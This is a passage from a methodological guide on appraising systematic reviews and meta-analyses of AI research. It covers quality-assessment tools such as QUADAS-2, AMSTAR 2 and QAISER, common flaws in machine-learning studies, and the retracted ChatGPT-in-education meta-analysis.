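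Martinez and colleagues concluded that all the papers "scored well", but they say they had implicitly applied the appraisal questions during selection, so this result was almost certain in advance. It doesn't help readers judge the review's findings, such as a 28.7% improvement from combining language models with a tool that detects design problems in code. For that, readers would need to know what the researchers compared the combination with and whether the code was new to the models. Martinez and colleagues note that the studies define accuracy in widely differing ways, so there were differences worth appraising.

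*Bridging Generation and Training* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reviews research on how flaws in training data relate to flaws in the code that language models write. Three people separately scored 134 candidate papers on eight criteria, each worth up to two points.

| Criterion | What it mainly measures |
|---|---|
| Relevance to the quality of generated code | Topic |
| Relevance to the quality of training data | Topic |
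| Detection and mitigation techniques | Topic: whether the paper proposes any |
| Methodological rigour | Clear description of a valid design |
| Depth of causal analysis | Evidence that data quality affects code quality |
| Data and experimental transparency | Reporting and sharing |
| Clarity and completeness | Reporting |
| Publication quality | Peer review, or a comparable standard for preprints |

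The team excluded 20 papers that scored below 10 out of 16 and kept 114. Before the three scorers discussed their differences, agreement between their totals was 0.717 on Krippendorff's alpha, a measure like kappa that also works for more than two people. By the usual convention, that is high enough for tentative conclusions. The team published the final score of each paper it kept, so readers can check those decisions.

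The criteria still mix topic with quality. A paper can enter the review with zero for rigour, because the three topic criteria, transparency and clarity can give it the ten points it needs. A careful study of generated code that doesn't discuss training data or propose a technique loses six points, so it reaches ten only if it scores full marks on everything else.

He and colleagues set the threshold after the first round of scoring. They explain that papers below it were off topic or weak on several criteria, but a threshold chosen at that point can end up favouring the papers a team already wants. The choice of threshold also matters a lot here, because 23 of the 114 papers scored exactly ten, so a minimum of 11 would have removed a fifth of the review. The team made up for some of this by recording, in the synthesis, the type of evidence and the limitations behind each of the 12 relationships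 it describes.

Readers can test any set of appraisal questions by imagining a study that is on topic and clearly written but has wrong results. If that study would get full marks, the questions don't measure quality.

### Reviews of AI for diagnosis

Medical reviewers have ready-made instruments for appraising studies. For studies of how accurately a test detects a disease, the usual one has been QUADAS-2, published in 2011. Raters answer a set of questions in each of four domains, then judge that domain's risk of bias as low, high or unclear. In the first three domains they also judge applicability, meaning how well the study fits the review's question.

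Jayakumar and colleagues checked whether reviewers of diagnostic AI used it. They searched MEDLINE and Embase for systematic reviews published from January 2000 to December 2020, and left out reviews about predicting future illness. Two people screened the records independently. The abstract reports 50 reviews, but the results and tables report 48, and the percentages are based on 48. Together the reviews covered 1,110 primary studies.

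Of the 48 teams, 36 (75%) appraised the studies they included, and 27 (56%) used QUADAS-2. Eleven of the 15 reviews of AI for photographs, such as images of the skin or the retina, used QUADAS-2, but only seven of the 23 reviews of AI for CT, MRI and similar scans did. Some of the other teams chose poorly suited instruments. For example, two reviews of brain scans in schizophrenia used the Jadad score, which was made for randomised trials.

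Jayakumar and colleagues then collected the ratings that the review teams had given their studies:

| Domain | What raters judge | Studies at high or unclear risk of bias (of 423) |
|---|---|---|
| Patient selection | Whether the patients represent those who would take the test | 243 (57.5%) |
| Index test | How the researchers ran and interpreted the test under study, here the AI system | 110 (26.0%) |
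| Reference standard | Whether the diagnosis they took as correct is reliable | 121 (28.6%) |
| Flow and timing | Whether all patients had the same reference test, at a suitable time, and stayed in the analysis | 157 (37.1%) |

The figures are approximate, because the numbers of studies given for the separate types of data add up to 504, not 423. Recalculating from the percentages for each type gives about 56%, 30%, 34% and 34%, so patient selection is still clearly the worst domain. More than half of the 243 studies in that row were rated "unclear", which usually means that the paper gave too little information. Jayakumar and colleagues also used the existing ratings unchanged, and some of the teams that made them may have been stricter than others.

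In their view, QUADAS-2 doesn't cover several ways in which a test of an AI system can go wrong. If researchers remove blurry images, the system looks more accurate than it would be in a clinic. If they train a system to find bowel polyps and exclude patients with inflamed bowels, it never has to tell polyps from inflammation. If the same data appear in both the training set and the test set, the measured accuracy is too high. The reference standard can also introduce bias. In a review of AI for detecting tuberculosis on chest X-rays, 32 of 33 studies had a high risk of bias because the researchers had relied on people's readings of the X-rays, without laboratory tests of the patients' sputum.

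Thirteen review teams listed difficulties with judging quality or particular biases among their limitations, and eight adapted an existing tool. One added questions from a checklist for AI in medical imaging, and another used only the QUADAS-2 items it thought applicable. These difficulties and adaptations are reasonable evidence that the tool fitted badly. The poor fit also casts doubt on the lowest figure in the table, because overlap between training and test data belongs under the index test, and a team that didn't think to look for it could easily have rated that domain as low risk.

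Jayakumar and colleagues proposed an extension called QUADAS-AI. Several of them were already helping to develop it, and the audit was a planned step in that work, so they weren't neutral about the need for it.

### Waiting for QUADAS-AI

The developers of QUADAS-AI announced it in 2021. Guni, Sounderajah and colleagues (2024), in *Revised Tool for the Quality Assessment of Diagnostic Accuracy Studies Using AI*, set out the remaining steps: a survey of experts, a discussion with patients, several rounds of voting on the items, and a trial with 20 to 30 users. They aimed to finish by the end of 2024. Kachmar, Mikhlin and colleagues (2026), in *Appraising Artificial Intelligence Studies in Dental and Maxillofacial Imaging*, looked for the finished tool in the medical database PubMed on 30 September 2026 and didn't find it.

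Reviews already report using QUADAS-AI, but they don't all mean the same thing by it. *Diagnostic Performance of Deep Learning and Radiomics in Extracranial Carotid Plaque Detection* describes a consensus-based tool with four domains, while *Deep learning for early diagnosis of uveal melanoma* describes one with five. *Detection and Management of Geographic Atrophy Secondary to Age-Related Macular Degeneration* reports that its reviewers found no complete list of items and compiled nine questions of their own. *Application of artificial intelligence in X-ray imaging analysis for knee arthroplasty* used QUADAS-2 because its reviewers judged that QUADAS-AI was still a draft. Readers who see "QUADAS-AI" in a review should check which questions the reviewers answered.

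Two other tools now cover much of the gap. One is PROBAST+AI, a 2025 update of an instrument for prediction models. Kachmar and colleagues explain that raters use it to judge how researchers developed a model separately from how they evaluated it, and that it covers data leakage, in which information from the test data reaches the model during training. The other is QUADAS-3, the general successor to QUADAS-2. The University of Bristol dates the new version to February 2026. According to the abstract of *Quadas-3* (2026), raters now judge each accuracy estimate instead of each study, and an "analysis" domain replaces flow and timing. A result from the researchers' own hospital can therefore get a different rating from one they report from another hospital.

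The choice of tool can change a review's evidence. For *Prediction of sentinel lymph node status in patients with early breast cancer*, reviewers rated the same 32 studies with QUADAS-2 and with the older PROBAST:

| Risk of bias | QUADAS-2 | PROBAST |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 9 | 3 |
| Unclear | 19 | 8 |
| High | 4 | 21 |

Only one study was rated at low risk of bias on both tools, and four of the nine rated low on QUADAS-2 were rated high on PROBAST. The reviewers excluded the four studies rated high on QUADAS-2 from their meta-analysis. Applying the same rule to the PROBAST ratings would have excluded 21 studies and left 11. The comparison doesn't prove that the stricter tool is right, but a reader told only that "most studies had a low or unclear risk of bias" needs to know which tool the reviewers used.

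Some reviewers also use reporting guidelines to judge risk of bias, although a study can meet every item of such a guideline by fully describing a bad design. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* acknowledges that it first described TRIPOD+AI, a reporting guideline, as a risk-of-bias tool, and that this was corrected in the published version. The same confusion could arise with STARD-AI, a reporting guideline for diagnostic studies (Sounderajah, Guni and colleagues, 2025, *The STARD-AI reporting guideline for diagnostic accuracy studies using artificial intelligence*).

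### Reviews of language models in health care

The closest thing to a newer audit is *Concerns of Using Large Language Models in Health Care Research and Practice* (Yarar, Addis and colleagues, 2026), which collected 42 systematic reviews from 2023 to 2025 and rated 40 of them "critically low" on AMSTAR 2 and the other two "low". Three of the reviews didn't state how many studies they had included. Because AMSTAR 2 rates a whole review, these results don't show how many teams skipped appraisal or did it badly, but they suggest that reviews in this area are no better than the earlier ones on diagnostic AI.

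Until recently, these reviewers also had no suitable tool. For *The Alberta Quality Assessment Tool* (2026), Ye, Mitchell and colleagues searched PubMed three times in 2025 for a risk-of-bias tool for studies in which people judge a language model's answers to medical questions. They found none, so they built one with a panel of 19 people, including doctors, computer scientists and patients. Raters consider where the questions came from, the reference answers, the model's answers, the people who judged them, and the outcomes.

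Four doctors without special training tried the tool on 16 studies, with two rating each study. They agreed on 86% of the judgements, with a kappa of 0.70. This is promising, but the sample was small and two of the four had helped to develop the tool. Agreement was lowest, with a kappa of 0.30, on how the researchers had selected the model's answers. This weakness matters because a model can give a different answer each time, and a researcher who picks the best one makes the model look more reliable than it is.

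### What to ask about a machine learning paper

There is no standard tool for appraising machine learning studies outside medicine. *Evaluation Frameworks for Clinical AI* lists one candidate, REFORMS, a 32-item checklist that Kapoor and colleagues published in 2024 for scientific work that uses machine learning. Whatever checklist they use, reviewers should check for four common problems.

The first is data leakage. Suppose researchers have 1,000 scans, five from each of 200 patients, and put a random 20% of the scans in the test set. More than 99% of the test scans will come from patients who also have scans in the training set. The model may recognise a patient's anatomy, or marks left by the scanner, and perform far better than it would on new patients. Reviewers should ask whether the researchers split the data by patient or, in software research, usually by project or date. Reviewers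 should also ask whether the researchers used the test data to choose features, settings or a decision threshold, which is a less visible form of leakage.

Testing an algorithm on data from another source is a further safeguard. Kachmar and colleagues cite a review of radiology algorithms in which 70 of 86 did worse on such data.

Contaminated benchmarks are a related problem. A benchmark is a standard set of test tasks, and it is contaminated if the tasks or their answers were in a model's training data. Researchers who use a commercial language model often can't inspect its training data. Reviewers can still compare the date when the tasks became public with the model's training cut-off, and check whether the researchers tried new or altered tasks. If neither check shows whether the benchmark was contaminated, an "unclear" rating is more honest than a low one, and Kachmar and colleagues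 advise reviewers to state which questions they could assess and which remain uncertain.

A weak baseline makes a new method look better. Suppose researchers report that their repair tool fixes 40% of bugs and an existing tool fixes 25%. If they spent weeks tuning their own tool and ran the other with its default settings, some of the 15-point difference may come from the extra tuning. Reviewers should ask whether the baseline was among the best methods available at the time, and whether it had the same data, computing power and tuning. They should also ask whether the researchers included a simple baseline, such as the underlying language model with a good prompt, since a complicated system may add little to it.

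Many results are less certain than they look because the researchers report one score from one run. If a model solves 71 of 100 tasks, its true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 61% to 79%. Another model that solves 68 may be just as good. Results also vary between runs, because training starts from random settings and language models choose their words partly at random. Reviewers should look for the number of runs, the spread of the scores and the number of test tasks. If a paper doesn't give the spread, they shouldn't treat a lead of two or three points as evidence that one model is better.

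| Problem | Question for each study | Reason for a "high risk" rating |
|---|---|---|
| Data leakage | Did the researchers keep related data on one side of the split and leave the test set alone until the end? | Scans of one patient, or files from one project, on both sides |
| Contaminated benchmark | Could the model have met the tasks or answers in training? | Old public tasks only, with no check on new ones |
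| Weak baseline | Did the competing method get the same data and tuning? | An outdated or untuned competitor |
| Missing variance | How many runs and test tasks were there, and how far did the scores spread? | One run, few tasks, and a small lead presented as real |

It is best to keep the four answers separate, because in a summed score a shared dataset and a clear description could make up for leakage that invalidates the whole result. *Disentangling Lung-Cancer CT/LDCT AI* (2026) rated 278 studies, using QUADAS-3 for those on detection and PROBAST+AI for the others, and kept the rating for each domain. *Artificial intelligence in deep brain stimulation for movement disorders* (2026) included 239 studies that were too varied for any existing tool to suit them all. Two people therefore judged every study on sample size and class balance, separation of patients between training and test sets,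 external validation, and availability of code, models or data. The review gave no total because nobody has validated a way to weight the parts. Software engineering reviews with a similar mix of studies could do the same.

The evidence on how well language models can appraise studies is thin and contradictory. *GUEST* cites two studies from 2024 in which models judged the risk of bias in randomised medical trials. Šuster and colleagues found that the models seldom beat trivial baselines, while Lai and colleagues reported substantial accuracy and consistency. Both teams tested models that are now old, on a type of study that is rare in computing. As with screening, a team that wants to use a model should first test it on a sample that people have also rated, and report the agreement for each question.

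## Checking how the findings were combined

After selecting and appraising their studies, reviewers still have to combine dozens of separate results into an answer. Readers should check how they did this, because a method that is good enough for describing a field may be useless for deciding which tool works.

### Five methods and what they can support

Suppose the team reviewing program-repair tools has 60 papers. It could combine them in any of these ways, and many teams use more than one:

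| Method | What the reviewers do | Example of a conclusion it can support |
|---|---|---|
| Counting categories | Sort the papers and count each group | 45 of the 60 papers test tools on Java code |
| Narrative summary | Describe the studies in words and discuss why their results differ | Tools seem to do worse on bugs that span several files |
| Thematic synthesis | Look for ideas that recur across studies and explain how they fit together | Programmers distrust fixes that they can't explain |
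| Vote counting | Count the studies for and against a claim | The studies disagree |
| Meta-analysis | Average the measured effects, giving larger studies more weight | Tools save about 10% of debugging time, and probably between 4% and 16% |

Category counts, and the mapping studies built on them, show only where researchers have been working. Cruzes and Dybå (2011), in *Research synthesis in software engineering*, warn that reviewers may count what is easy to classify instead of what matters.

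A narrative summary can support a reasoned judgement if readers can trace it back to the studies. Cruzes and Dybå describe a review of methods for choosing which tests to rerun after a change to a program. The review included a diagram with arrows from each technique to the ones that had outperformed it. Thicker arrows meant more studies, darker arrows meant stronger evidence, and the written summary followed the diagram. If reviewers only describe the papers one by one, readers have to combine the findings themselves.

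Thematic synthesis suits interviews and case studies. In *Recommended Steps for Thematic Synthesis in Software Engineering*, Cruzes and Dybå explain that reviewers identify themes that recur across studies, interpret them and draw conclusions. If programmers in several interview studies complain about checking the fixes that tools generate, reviewers might propose that the checking uses up the time the tools save, an explanation that others can then test. The reviewers can't tell how many programmers have this problem, because interviewers rarely choose people at random.

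Meta-analysis gives the most precise answer, but studies in software engineering often differ too much for it.

### How software engineers combined their studies

Cruzes and Dybå wanted to know which of these methods software engineers used. They searched for papers from January 2005 to July 2010 with "systematic review" in the title, and added ten reviews from the early audits by Kitchenham and colleagues. Cruzes extracted the data from the resulting 49 reviews and Dybå checked it.

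| Method the reviewers actually used | Reviews |
|---|---|
| None (the reviewers only mapped the topic) | 24 |
| Narrative summary | 9 |
| Thematic synthesis | 8 |
| Comparative analysis, such as tables of studies for and against a claim | 4 |
| Meta-analysis | 2 |
| Case survey | 1 |
| Meta-ethnography, which translates the ideas of qualitative studies into one another | 1 |

A mapping study needs no synthesis, but Cruzes and Dybå judged that 26 of the 49 reviews aimed to answer a question about the evidence or support a decision, and that eight of those 26 did not combine their findings. The same research group wrote both meta-analyses, using the same 103 experiments. The meta-analyses examined the statistical power and effect sizes of experiments across software engineering, so neither shows whether a particular technique works.

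Only ten teams cited a source for their method of synthesis, and some of the sources were unsuitable. One team cited a paper on mapping studies as its source for narrative synthesis. Many teams also had little to combine, because they had included papers without data. In one review, 117 of the 173 included papers were advocacy, proofs of concept or experience reports.

Cruzes and Dybå suspect that the early audits made the problem worse. Those audits used DARE, a medical instrument with five criteria, and a review must meet the synthesis criterion to enter the DARE database. Kitchenham and colleagues used only the other four, so a review could get full marks without combining the findings of its studies.

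These figures are old, and two people made all the classifications. But a decade later the CHI audit found something similar in another field, with 29 of 41 reviews mainly counting categories.

### Why "most papers report an improvement" is weak evidence

Ralph and Baltes reject vote counting because it ignores the size and quality of the studies. Vote counting can also give the wrong result even when the studies are all the same size and equally careful.

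To compare studies that used different tests, researchers calculate a standardised mean difference. This is the gap between two groups' average scores, divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely individual scores spread. If the difference is 0.4 and scores follow a bell curve, the average student in the higher-scoring group outscores about 66% of the other group.

Suppose a coding assistant raises students' scores by 0.4 standard deviations, and ten teams each test it on 20 students with the assistant and 20 without. Because the groups are so small, each team has less than one chance in four of getting a statistically significant result, meaning one that would arise less than 5% of the time if the assistant made no difference. On average, two teams will report a benefit and eight will report no significant difference. A reviewer who counts these results as votes would conclude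 that the assistant doesn't help. A meta-analyst would combine the data from all 400 students and estimate an effect of about 0.4, give or take 0.2, which is clearly above zero.

Unpublished failures distort the count in the other direction. Suppose the assistant has no effect, and 40 teams test it in groups of the same size. By chance, the assisted students do better in 20 of the tests and worse in the other 20. All 20 teams with good results publish them, but only five of the others do. A reviewer will find 25 papers, and in 20 of them (80%) the assisted students did better. A meta-analyst who pooled the 25 would also wrongly report an average effect of about 0.15.

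Publication bias is the tendency for favorable results to be published more often than unfavorable ones. Ropovik, Adamkovic and Greger (2021) point out in *Neglect of publication bias compromises meta-analyses of educational research* that it inflates estimated effects by an unknown amount. The problem is probably at least as bad for new software, because people who build a tool have little reason to publish a comparison that it lost. Readers should therefore expect most papers to report an improvement whether or not the tools are any good.

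### A contested meta-analysis of ChatGPT in education

In May 2025, Jin Wang and Wenxiang Fan of Hangzhou Normal University published a meta-analysis in *Humanities & Social Sciences Communications*. They pooled 51 studies from November 2022 to February 2025 that compared students who used ChatGPT with students who didn't. Some were experiments, and others were quasi-experiments, in which researchers don't assign students to groups at random.

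Wang and Fan reported that ChatGPT had an effect of g = 0.867 on learning performance. Hedges' g is a standardised mean difference corrected for small samples. An effect that large would put the average ChatGPT user ahead of about 81% of students who did not use it. They also reported effects of 0.456 on students' perceptions of their learning and 0.457 on higher-order thinking. According to Plagiarism Today's *Study Claiming AI Helps Students Learn Retracted* (2026), researchers cited the paper over 500 times, and people in the education technology business used it to promote AI products.

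Other teams got similar figures. Deng and colleagues pooled 62 studies and reported 0.70. Yu, Yu and colleagues (2025) reported 0.961 for university students, with a 95% confidence interval (the range of average effects that fits the data reasonably well) from 0.706 to 1.216. This agreement is weaker support than it seems because 31 of Wang and Fan's 51 papers were also in Deng and colleagues' review, as Lawson, Martella and colleagues (2026) found in *Color Me Confounded*.

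#### Errors in the analysis

Soon after the paper came out, Magnus Ingebrigtsen and Marko Lukic of the Arctic University of Norway wrote *Substantial Errors Invalidate the Conclusion from Wang and Fan (2025) About ChatGPT*, which described numerous errors in the extracted data, inconsistent reporting and problems with the analysis. They had corresponded with Wang and Fan for two weeks without resolving these, and asked the journal to consider a retraction.

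According to Plagiarism Today, they complained that the number of included studies was inconsistent and that Wang and Fan had not weighted the studies properly. Weighting can change a result a lot. If a study of 200 students finds an effect of 0.1 and a study of 20 students finds 1.2, the plain average is 0.65, but the average weighted by number of students is 0.2.

Ingebrigtsen and Lukic also said that the paper's own forest plot pointed to an effect of about 0.5. A forest plot shows each study's effect and its uncertainty in a separate row, with the pooled result at the bottom. Any reader can compare that bottom row with the figure in the abstract in less than a minute.

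#### Unfair comparisons

Lawson and colleagues went back to the 51 papers. One was a duplicate, one had been retracted, one had no control group, and one was itself a meta-analysis. In two more, the students never used ChatGPT themselves. Excluding these six left 45 papers with 46 comparisons.

Two people then checked whether the groups in each comparison had differed only in their use of ChatGPT. They looked at teaching methods, learning time and, where the researchers had measured learning directly, practice for the final test.

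| Was this the same for both groups? | Yes or probably | No or probably not | Too little information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teaching methods (46 comparisons) | 4 | 17 | 25 |
| Time spent learning (46) | 16 | 2 | 28 |
| Practice for the final test (36) | 15 | 4 | 17 |

In 16 of the 17 comparisons where the two groups were taught differently, the difference favoured the ChatGPT group. For example, researchers might let one group look things up with ChatGPT while the other solves the same problems with no help. If the ChatGPT group learns more, the reason may be that it had help, and a textbook might have worked as well. Comparing software against a weak baseline creates the same problem.

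In eight comparisons, the ChatGPT group could also use it during the final test, which is like comparing an open-book exam with a closed-book one. Ten others did not measure learning directly and often relied on questionnaires about things like motivation. Of the remaining 28 comparisons, 18 showed a significant advantage for ChatGPT, but Lawson and colleagues could confirm that the conditions were fair in only two of them.

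Many cases were unclear, which limits this critique. Only three of the 46 comparisons clearly passed every check, but 29 pass if we assume the researchers met the checks wherever they didn't describe what they did. It is therefore safer to say that most of these comparisons can't be verified than that most were unfair.

Weidlich, Gašević and colleagues (2025) made similar criticisms of this literature in *ChatGPT in education*. They objected to vague treatments, poor control groups and tests with no clear link to lasting learning, and concluded that the pooled effects could be too low or too high. Weidlich also worked on the study by Lawson and colleagues, so the two papers aren't fully independent. *Research Syntheses on AI in Education Offer Limited Educational Insights* also criticises the choice of outcome measures.

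#### Heterogeneity

Heterogeneity is variation between studies beyond what chance would produce. The usual statistic, I², estimates the percentage of the variation in results that comes from heterogeneity. *A Meta-Review of AI-Powered Chatbots and Their Impact on Learning Outcomes* combined 12 meta-analyses and found an average effect of 0.74 with an I² of 83.5%, so chance accounts for only about a sixth of the variation.

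Unlike I², a prediction interval shows how far apart the effects are, because it gives the range in which the effect in a new, similar study would probably fall. *Effect of Artificial Intelligence on Learning* gathered 1,840 effect sizes from 67 meta-analyses of AI in education. Its prediction interval ran from −1.521 to 1.908, or from serious harm to very large benefit. If the effects follow a bell curve, about four in ten are negative. The researchers looked for types of study in which AI consistently helped and found none.

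A confidence interval can be narrow while the prediction interval is this wide, because a meta-analysis with enough studies can estimate the average effect precisely even if the effects vary widely between studies. A teacher deciding whether to use ChatGPT needs the prediction interval, which many meta-analysts leave out.

#### Publication bias

Meta-analysts look for publication bias by comparing small studies with large ones. A funnel plot shows each study's effect against its precision, and the small studies should scatter evenly around the average. If the small studies with poor results are missing, their authors may not have published them.

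Analysts have two common ways to adjust the average. With a selection model, they estimate how much less likely researchers are to publish non-significant results, and correct for it. With a regression, they use the relation between effect and precision to estimate what a perfectly precise study would find.

After such adjustments, the average in the study of 67 meta-analyses fell to 0.196, about a third of its original size. The 95% credible interval, which probably contains the true average if the model is right, ran from 0.000 to 0.323. An effect of 0.196 would put the average AI user ahead of only 58% of people who didn't use AI. *Adjusting for Publication Bias Reveals No Evidence for the Effect of ChatGPT* reanalysed Wang and Fan's results. All three effects shrank greatly, and the evidence for a benefit disappeared.

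The adjustments depend on assumptions, so they don't prove that ChatGPT is useless. Small studies can have larger effects for reasons other than publication bias, such as closer supervision in small classes. Publication bias may also differ between subjects. *LLAMA LIMA* (2026), a meta-analysis of generative AI in mathematics learning that is updated as new studies appear, averaged the results of both kinds of adjustment. It put the probability of publication bias at only 27% and estimated an effect of 0.50, but its interval, from 0.00 to 0.72, allows for almost no benefit.

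#### The retraction

The journal retracted Wang and Fan's paper on 22 April 2026, according to Lawson and colleagues, though Plagiarism Today says May. The notice cited discrepancies that undermined the editor's confidence in the analysis and its conclusions. Springer Nature said that Wang and Fan never responded when it contacted them.

The retraction came almost a year after publication, but readers could have been suspicious from the start. Lawson and colleagues point out that effects of 0.70 or 0.87 would make ChatGPT, a general-purpose chatbot, more effective than software designed to tutor students. A pooled effect larger than that of the best specialised alternative is a reason to check the included studies before acting on it.

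### Pooling benchmark scores

Reviewers in computing often want to average benchmark scores. The simplest kinds of meta-analysis treat each study as independent evidence, but studies of AI models often use the same tasks.

Medical researchers have a similar problem when several teams use the same patient registry. Zhang, Friede and Mathes (2026), in *Identifying the potential of sample overlap in evidence synthesis of observational studies*, explain that counting the same observation several times adds no information, but makes a meta-analysis seem more precise than it is. Meta-analysts usually can't see the patients' records, so Zhang and colleagues propose comparing details reported in the papers, such as the years, regions and ages covered. Two studies with no years in common, for example, can't share an observation. Meta-analysts can then find the largest set of studies without overlap.

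Overlap is easier to spot in AI papers, because researchers usually name the benchmark they used. Suppose ten teams test the same model on the same 400 bugs, and each finds that it fixes about half. A reviewer who treats these as 4,000 separate tests will calculate a margin of error of about 1.5 percentage points. With only 400 different bugs, the margin is about 5 points. The repeated runs show how much the model's answers vary from run to run, but not how it would do on other bugs. If some of the teams copied the score from an earlier paper instead of running the model, their figures add no new evidence.

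Scores on the same benchmark can also measure different things. Two teams may report results for the same model but use different versions or prompts, or allow different numbers of attempts. Suppose a model has a 20% chance of fixing each bug on each attempt. A team that allows one attempt will report a score of about 20%. A team that allows ten and counts a bug as fixed if any attempt works will report about 89%, provided the attempts are independent. Averaging the two scores gives about 55%, which is not the model's success rate under either team's rules.

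Averaging results from different years causes a similar problem. If models fixed 20% of the bugs in last year's papers and 60% in this year's, the average of 40% is too high for the old models and too low for the new ones. A commercial language model may change or disappear while reviewers are still screening papers, whereas medical reviewers can usually assume that a drug is the same as it was five years ago.

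Reviewers can avoid some of this by pooling differences instead of scores. If each team tested a new tool and a baseline on the same bugs with the same underlying model, the difference between the two scores is easier to compare across papers than either score. An unfair baseline can still distort the difference, which also shrinks as scores approach 100%, so reviewers should show the original scores too.

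Meta-analyses also need to account for results that share tasks or come from the same paper, and the statistical tools for this are still incomplete. *LLAMA LIMA* could account for several effects from one study when it tested for publication bias, but its software couldn't handle correlations between their errors.

For most reviews of AI systems, a table is more useful than a pooled score. It should have one row per result, with the benchmark and its version, the exact model, the number of attempts and the date of the test. If the reviewers have the money and the systems are still available, they can rerun all the systems under the same conditions. Updating the review as new results appear also helps. Between two versions of *LLAMA LIMA*, the pooled effect fell by 0.05, which readers of a one-off review would not have seen.

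## Scoring a whole review

Appraisal instruments are meant to give a single verdict on a review, so that someone choosing between several reviews of one topic doesn't have to check every step of each. An assessor answers a fixed list of questions about the review, then follows a rule to turn the answers into a score or rating. These rules differ so much that the same review can be rated near the top on one instrument and at the very bottom on another.

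### DARE

The instrument that software engineers use most began as an entrance test. The Centre for Reviews and Dissemination at the University of York kept a database of health care reviews, the Database of Abstracts of Reviews of Effects (DARE), and admitted a review only if it met enough of these criteria:

1. The reviewers reported their inclusion and exclusion criteria.
2. The search was adequate.
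3. The reviewers synthesised the included studies.
4. They assessed the quality of those studies.
5. They gave enough detail about each study.

The centre added the criterion on synthesis in 2008, so the older version has four criteria and the newer one has five. Costal, Farré and colleagues (2021) report in *How Tertiary Studies perform Quality Assessment of Secondary Studies in Software Engineering* that, under the newer version, a review had to meet at least four criteria to be admitted, including those on inclusion criteria, search and synthesis.

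Kitchenham and colleagues turned the test into a score for their early audits. They gave 1 point for "yes", 0.5 for "partly" and 0 for "no", and added up the points. A review that York would have rejected got a lower total instead.

Auditors then wrote rules for awarding the points. In *Machine Learning for Software Engineering*, a search earns a full point if the reviewers used at least four digital libraries and some further method, such as snowballing. Three or four libraries alone earn half a point, and one or two earn nothing. This is easy to apply, but it rewards effort whether or not the extra searching found anything. Costal and colleagues searched only Scopus and didn't snowball, so their own search would score zero. Yet when they ran equivalent searches in five other libraries, they found only five papers that Scopus had missed, and none of the five was relevant. (This was a check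 on the database, not on their search term, "tertiary study", which would miss an audit that called itself an umbrella review.)

### One review, two verdicts

Suppose the team reviewing program-repair tools publishes its review of 60 studies. The inclusion criteria are clear, and a table describes every study. The team searched four databases, tested its search string and snowballed. It sorted the findings into themes but cited no method for this, and it didn't assess the studies' quality. It had no protocol, and it doesn't list the papers it rejected after reading them in full.

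| DARE question | What an assessor finds | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Inclusion and exclusion criteria | Clear | 1 |
| Search | Four databases and snowballing | 1 |
| Synthesis | Themes, but no cited method | 0.5 |
| Quality of the included studies | Not assessed | 0 |
| Details of each study | A full table | 1 |
| Total | | 3.5 |

*Landscaping Systematic Mapping Studies in Software Engineering*, a tertiary study that scored 210 mapping studies, rates totals from 0.5 to 2 as low quality, 2.5 to 3 as medium and 3.5 to 5 as high. The program-repair review falls in the high band. York would have rejected it, because York required four of the five criteria and the review fully meets only three.

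The total also doesn't show what is wrong with a review. Thirty different combinations of answers add up to 3.5. Another review could score 3.5 with a careful appraisal and synthesis but a search of only one database, which might have missed half the literature.

AMSTAR 2, the medical instrument, has 16 items, but assessors don't add up the item scores. Its developers suggest treating seven items as critical, though assessors may change the list before they start. A review with no critical flaws rates "high" if it has at most one non-critical weakness and "moderate" if it has more. One critical flaw makes a review "low", and two or more make it "critically low".

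| Critical item in AMSTAR 2 | Program-repair review |
|---|---|
| 2. A protocol written before the review | Flaw: none |
| 4. A comprehensive search | Met, at least in part |
| 7. A list of excluded studies, with reasons | Flaw: none |
| 9. A satisfactory assessment of risk of bias | Flaw: none |
| 11. Suitable methods of meta-analysis | Doesn't apply |
| 13. Risk of bias taken into account in the conclusions | Flaw: nobody assessed it |
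| 15. An investigation of publication bias in any pooled result | Doesn't apply |

The review has four critical flaws, so its rating is "critically low". The team could fix three of them by posting the list of rejected papers, appraising the 60 studies and rewriting the conclusions to match. That would raise the rating only to "low", because the fourth flaw is the lack of a protocol, which has to be written before the review begins.

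Each verdict suits a different reader. A doctoral student who wants to know which repair tools researchers have tested, and on which programming languages, needs clear criteria, a wide search and a good table of studies. The DARE score mostly reflects those. A company that wants to know which tool to buy needs to know whether the 60 studies were any good, so "critically low" is the better guide. DARE can also serve as a quick filter for a team collecting reviews for a tertiary study, since its questions were first used as a filter.

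AMSTAR 2 was built for reviews of medical treatments, so when a computing review rates poorly, it matters which items lowered the rating. A missing protocol is a weakness in any field when reviewers conclude that something works, but not framing the question in the medical way is little evidence that a software engineering review is poor.

### An instrument for software engineering

Usman, Ali and Wohlin adapted AMSTAR 2 to create QAISER, which they present in *A Quality Assessment Instrument for Systematic Literature Reviews in Software Engineering*. They objected that DARE doesn't cover the protocol or how reviewers selected studies and extracted data, and that three of its criteria only require an assessor to check whether something is present. An assessor using QAISER must also judge whether the inclusion criteria suit the review's question.

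Usman and colleagues went through AMSTAR 2 item by item, compared it with guidance on software engineering reviews, and showed a draft to four experts. They replaced the items on meta-analysis, which is rare in the field, with a general item on synthesis. On the experts' advice, they dropped the item on who funded the included studies. They added items on why the review was needed, how reliably the reviewers did the appraisal, and whether the recommendations follow from the results.

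They also made one of the medical rules stricter. If two people checked only a sample of the papers together, a team can get a full "yes" for selection under AMSTAR 2 but only a "partial yes" under QAISER. They loosened another rule, which in an early version of QAISER required a publicly available protocol. When the three tried QAISER on published reviews, they found that most authors had put the necessary parts of the protocol in the paper itself, so they now accept that too.

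An assessor answers 15 items, then looks for major and minor weaknesses in seven groups:

| Group | Items |
|---|---|
| Motivation | Need for the review |
| Plan | Protocol |
| Identification and selection | Criteria, search, selection process, rejected papers |
| Data collection and appraisal | Extraction, description of studies, appraisal questions, appraisal process |
| Synthesis | Method, effect of study quality, effect of study characteristics |
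| Recommendations and conclusions | Whether they are appropriate |
| Conflict of interest | Funding, and the reviewers' own earlier research on the topic |

The assessor then rates the review's reliability and its relevance, each from high to critically low. Relevance depends on the review's motivation and recommendations. A review can therefore rate high on one and low on the other.

The program-repair review would get a "no" for not listing the papers it rejected, for both appraisal items, and for the item on how study quality affects the results. As a rule of thumb, any "no" suggests a major weakness in its group of items. The review would therefore have major weaknesses in selection, appraisal and synthesis, and a review with all three is rated critically low for reliability. If the team had called the paper a mapping study, the assessor could have skipped the items on appraisal and on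 the method of synthesis, and the rating would have been much milder.

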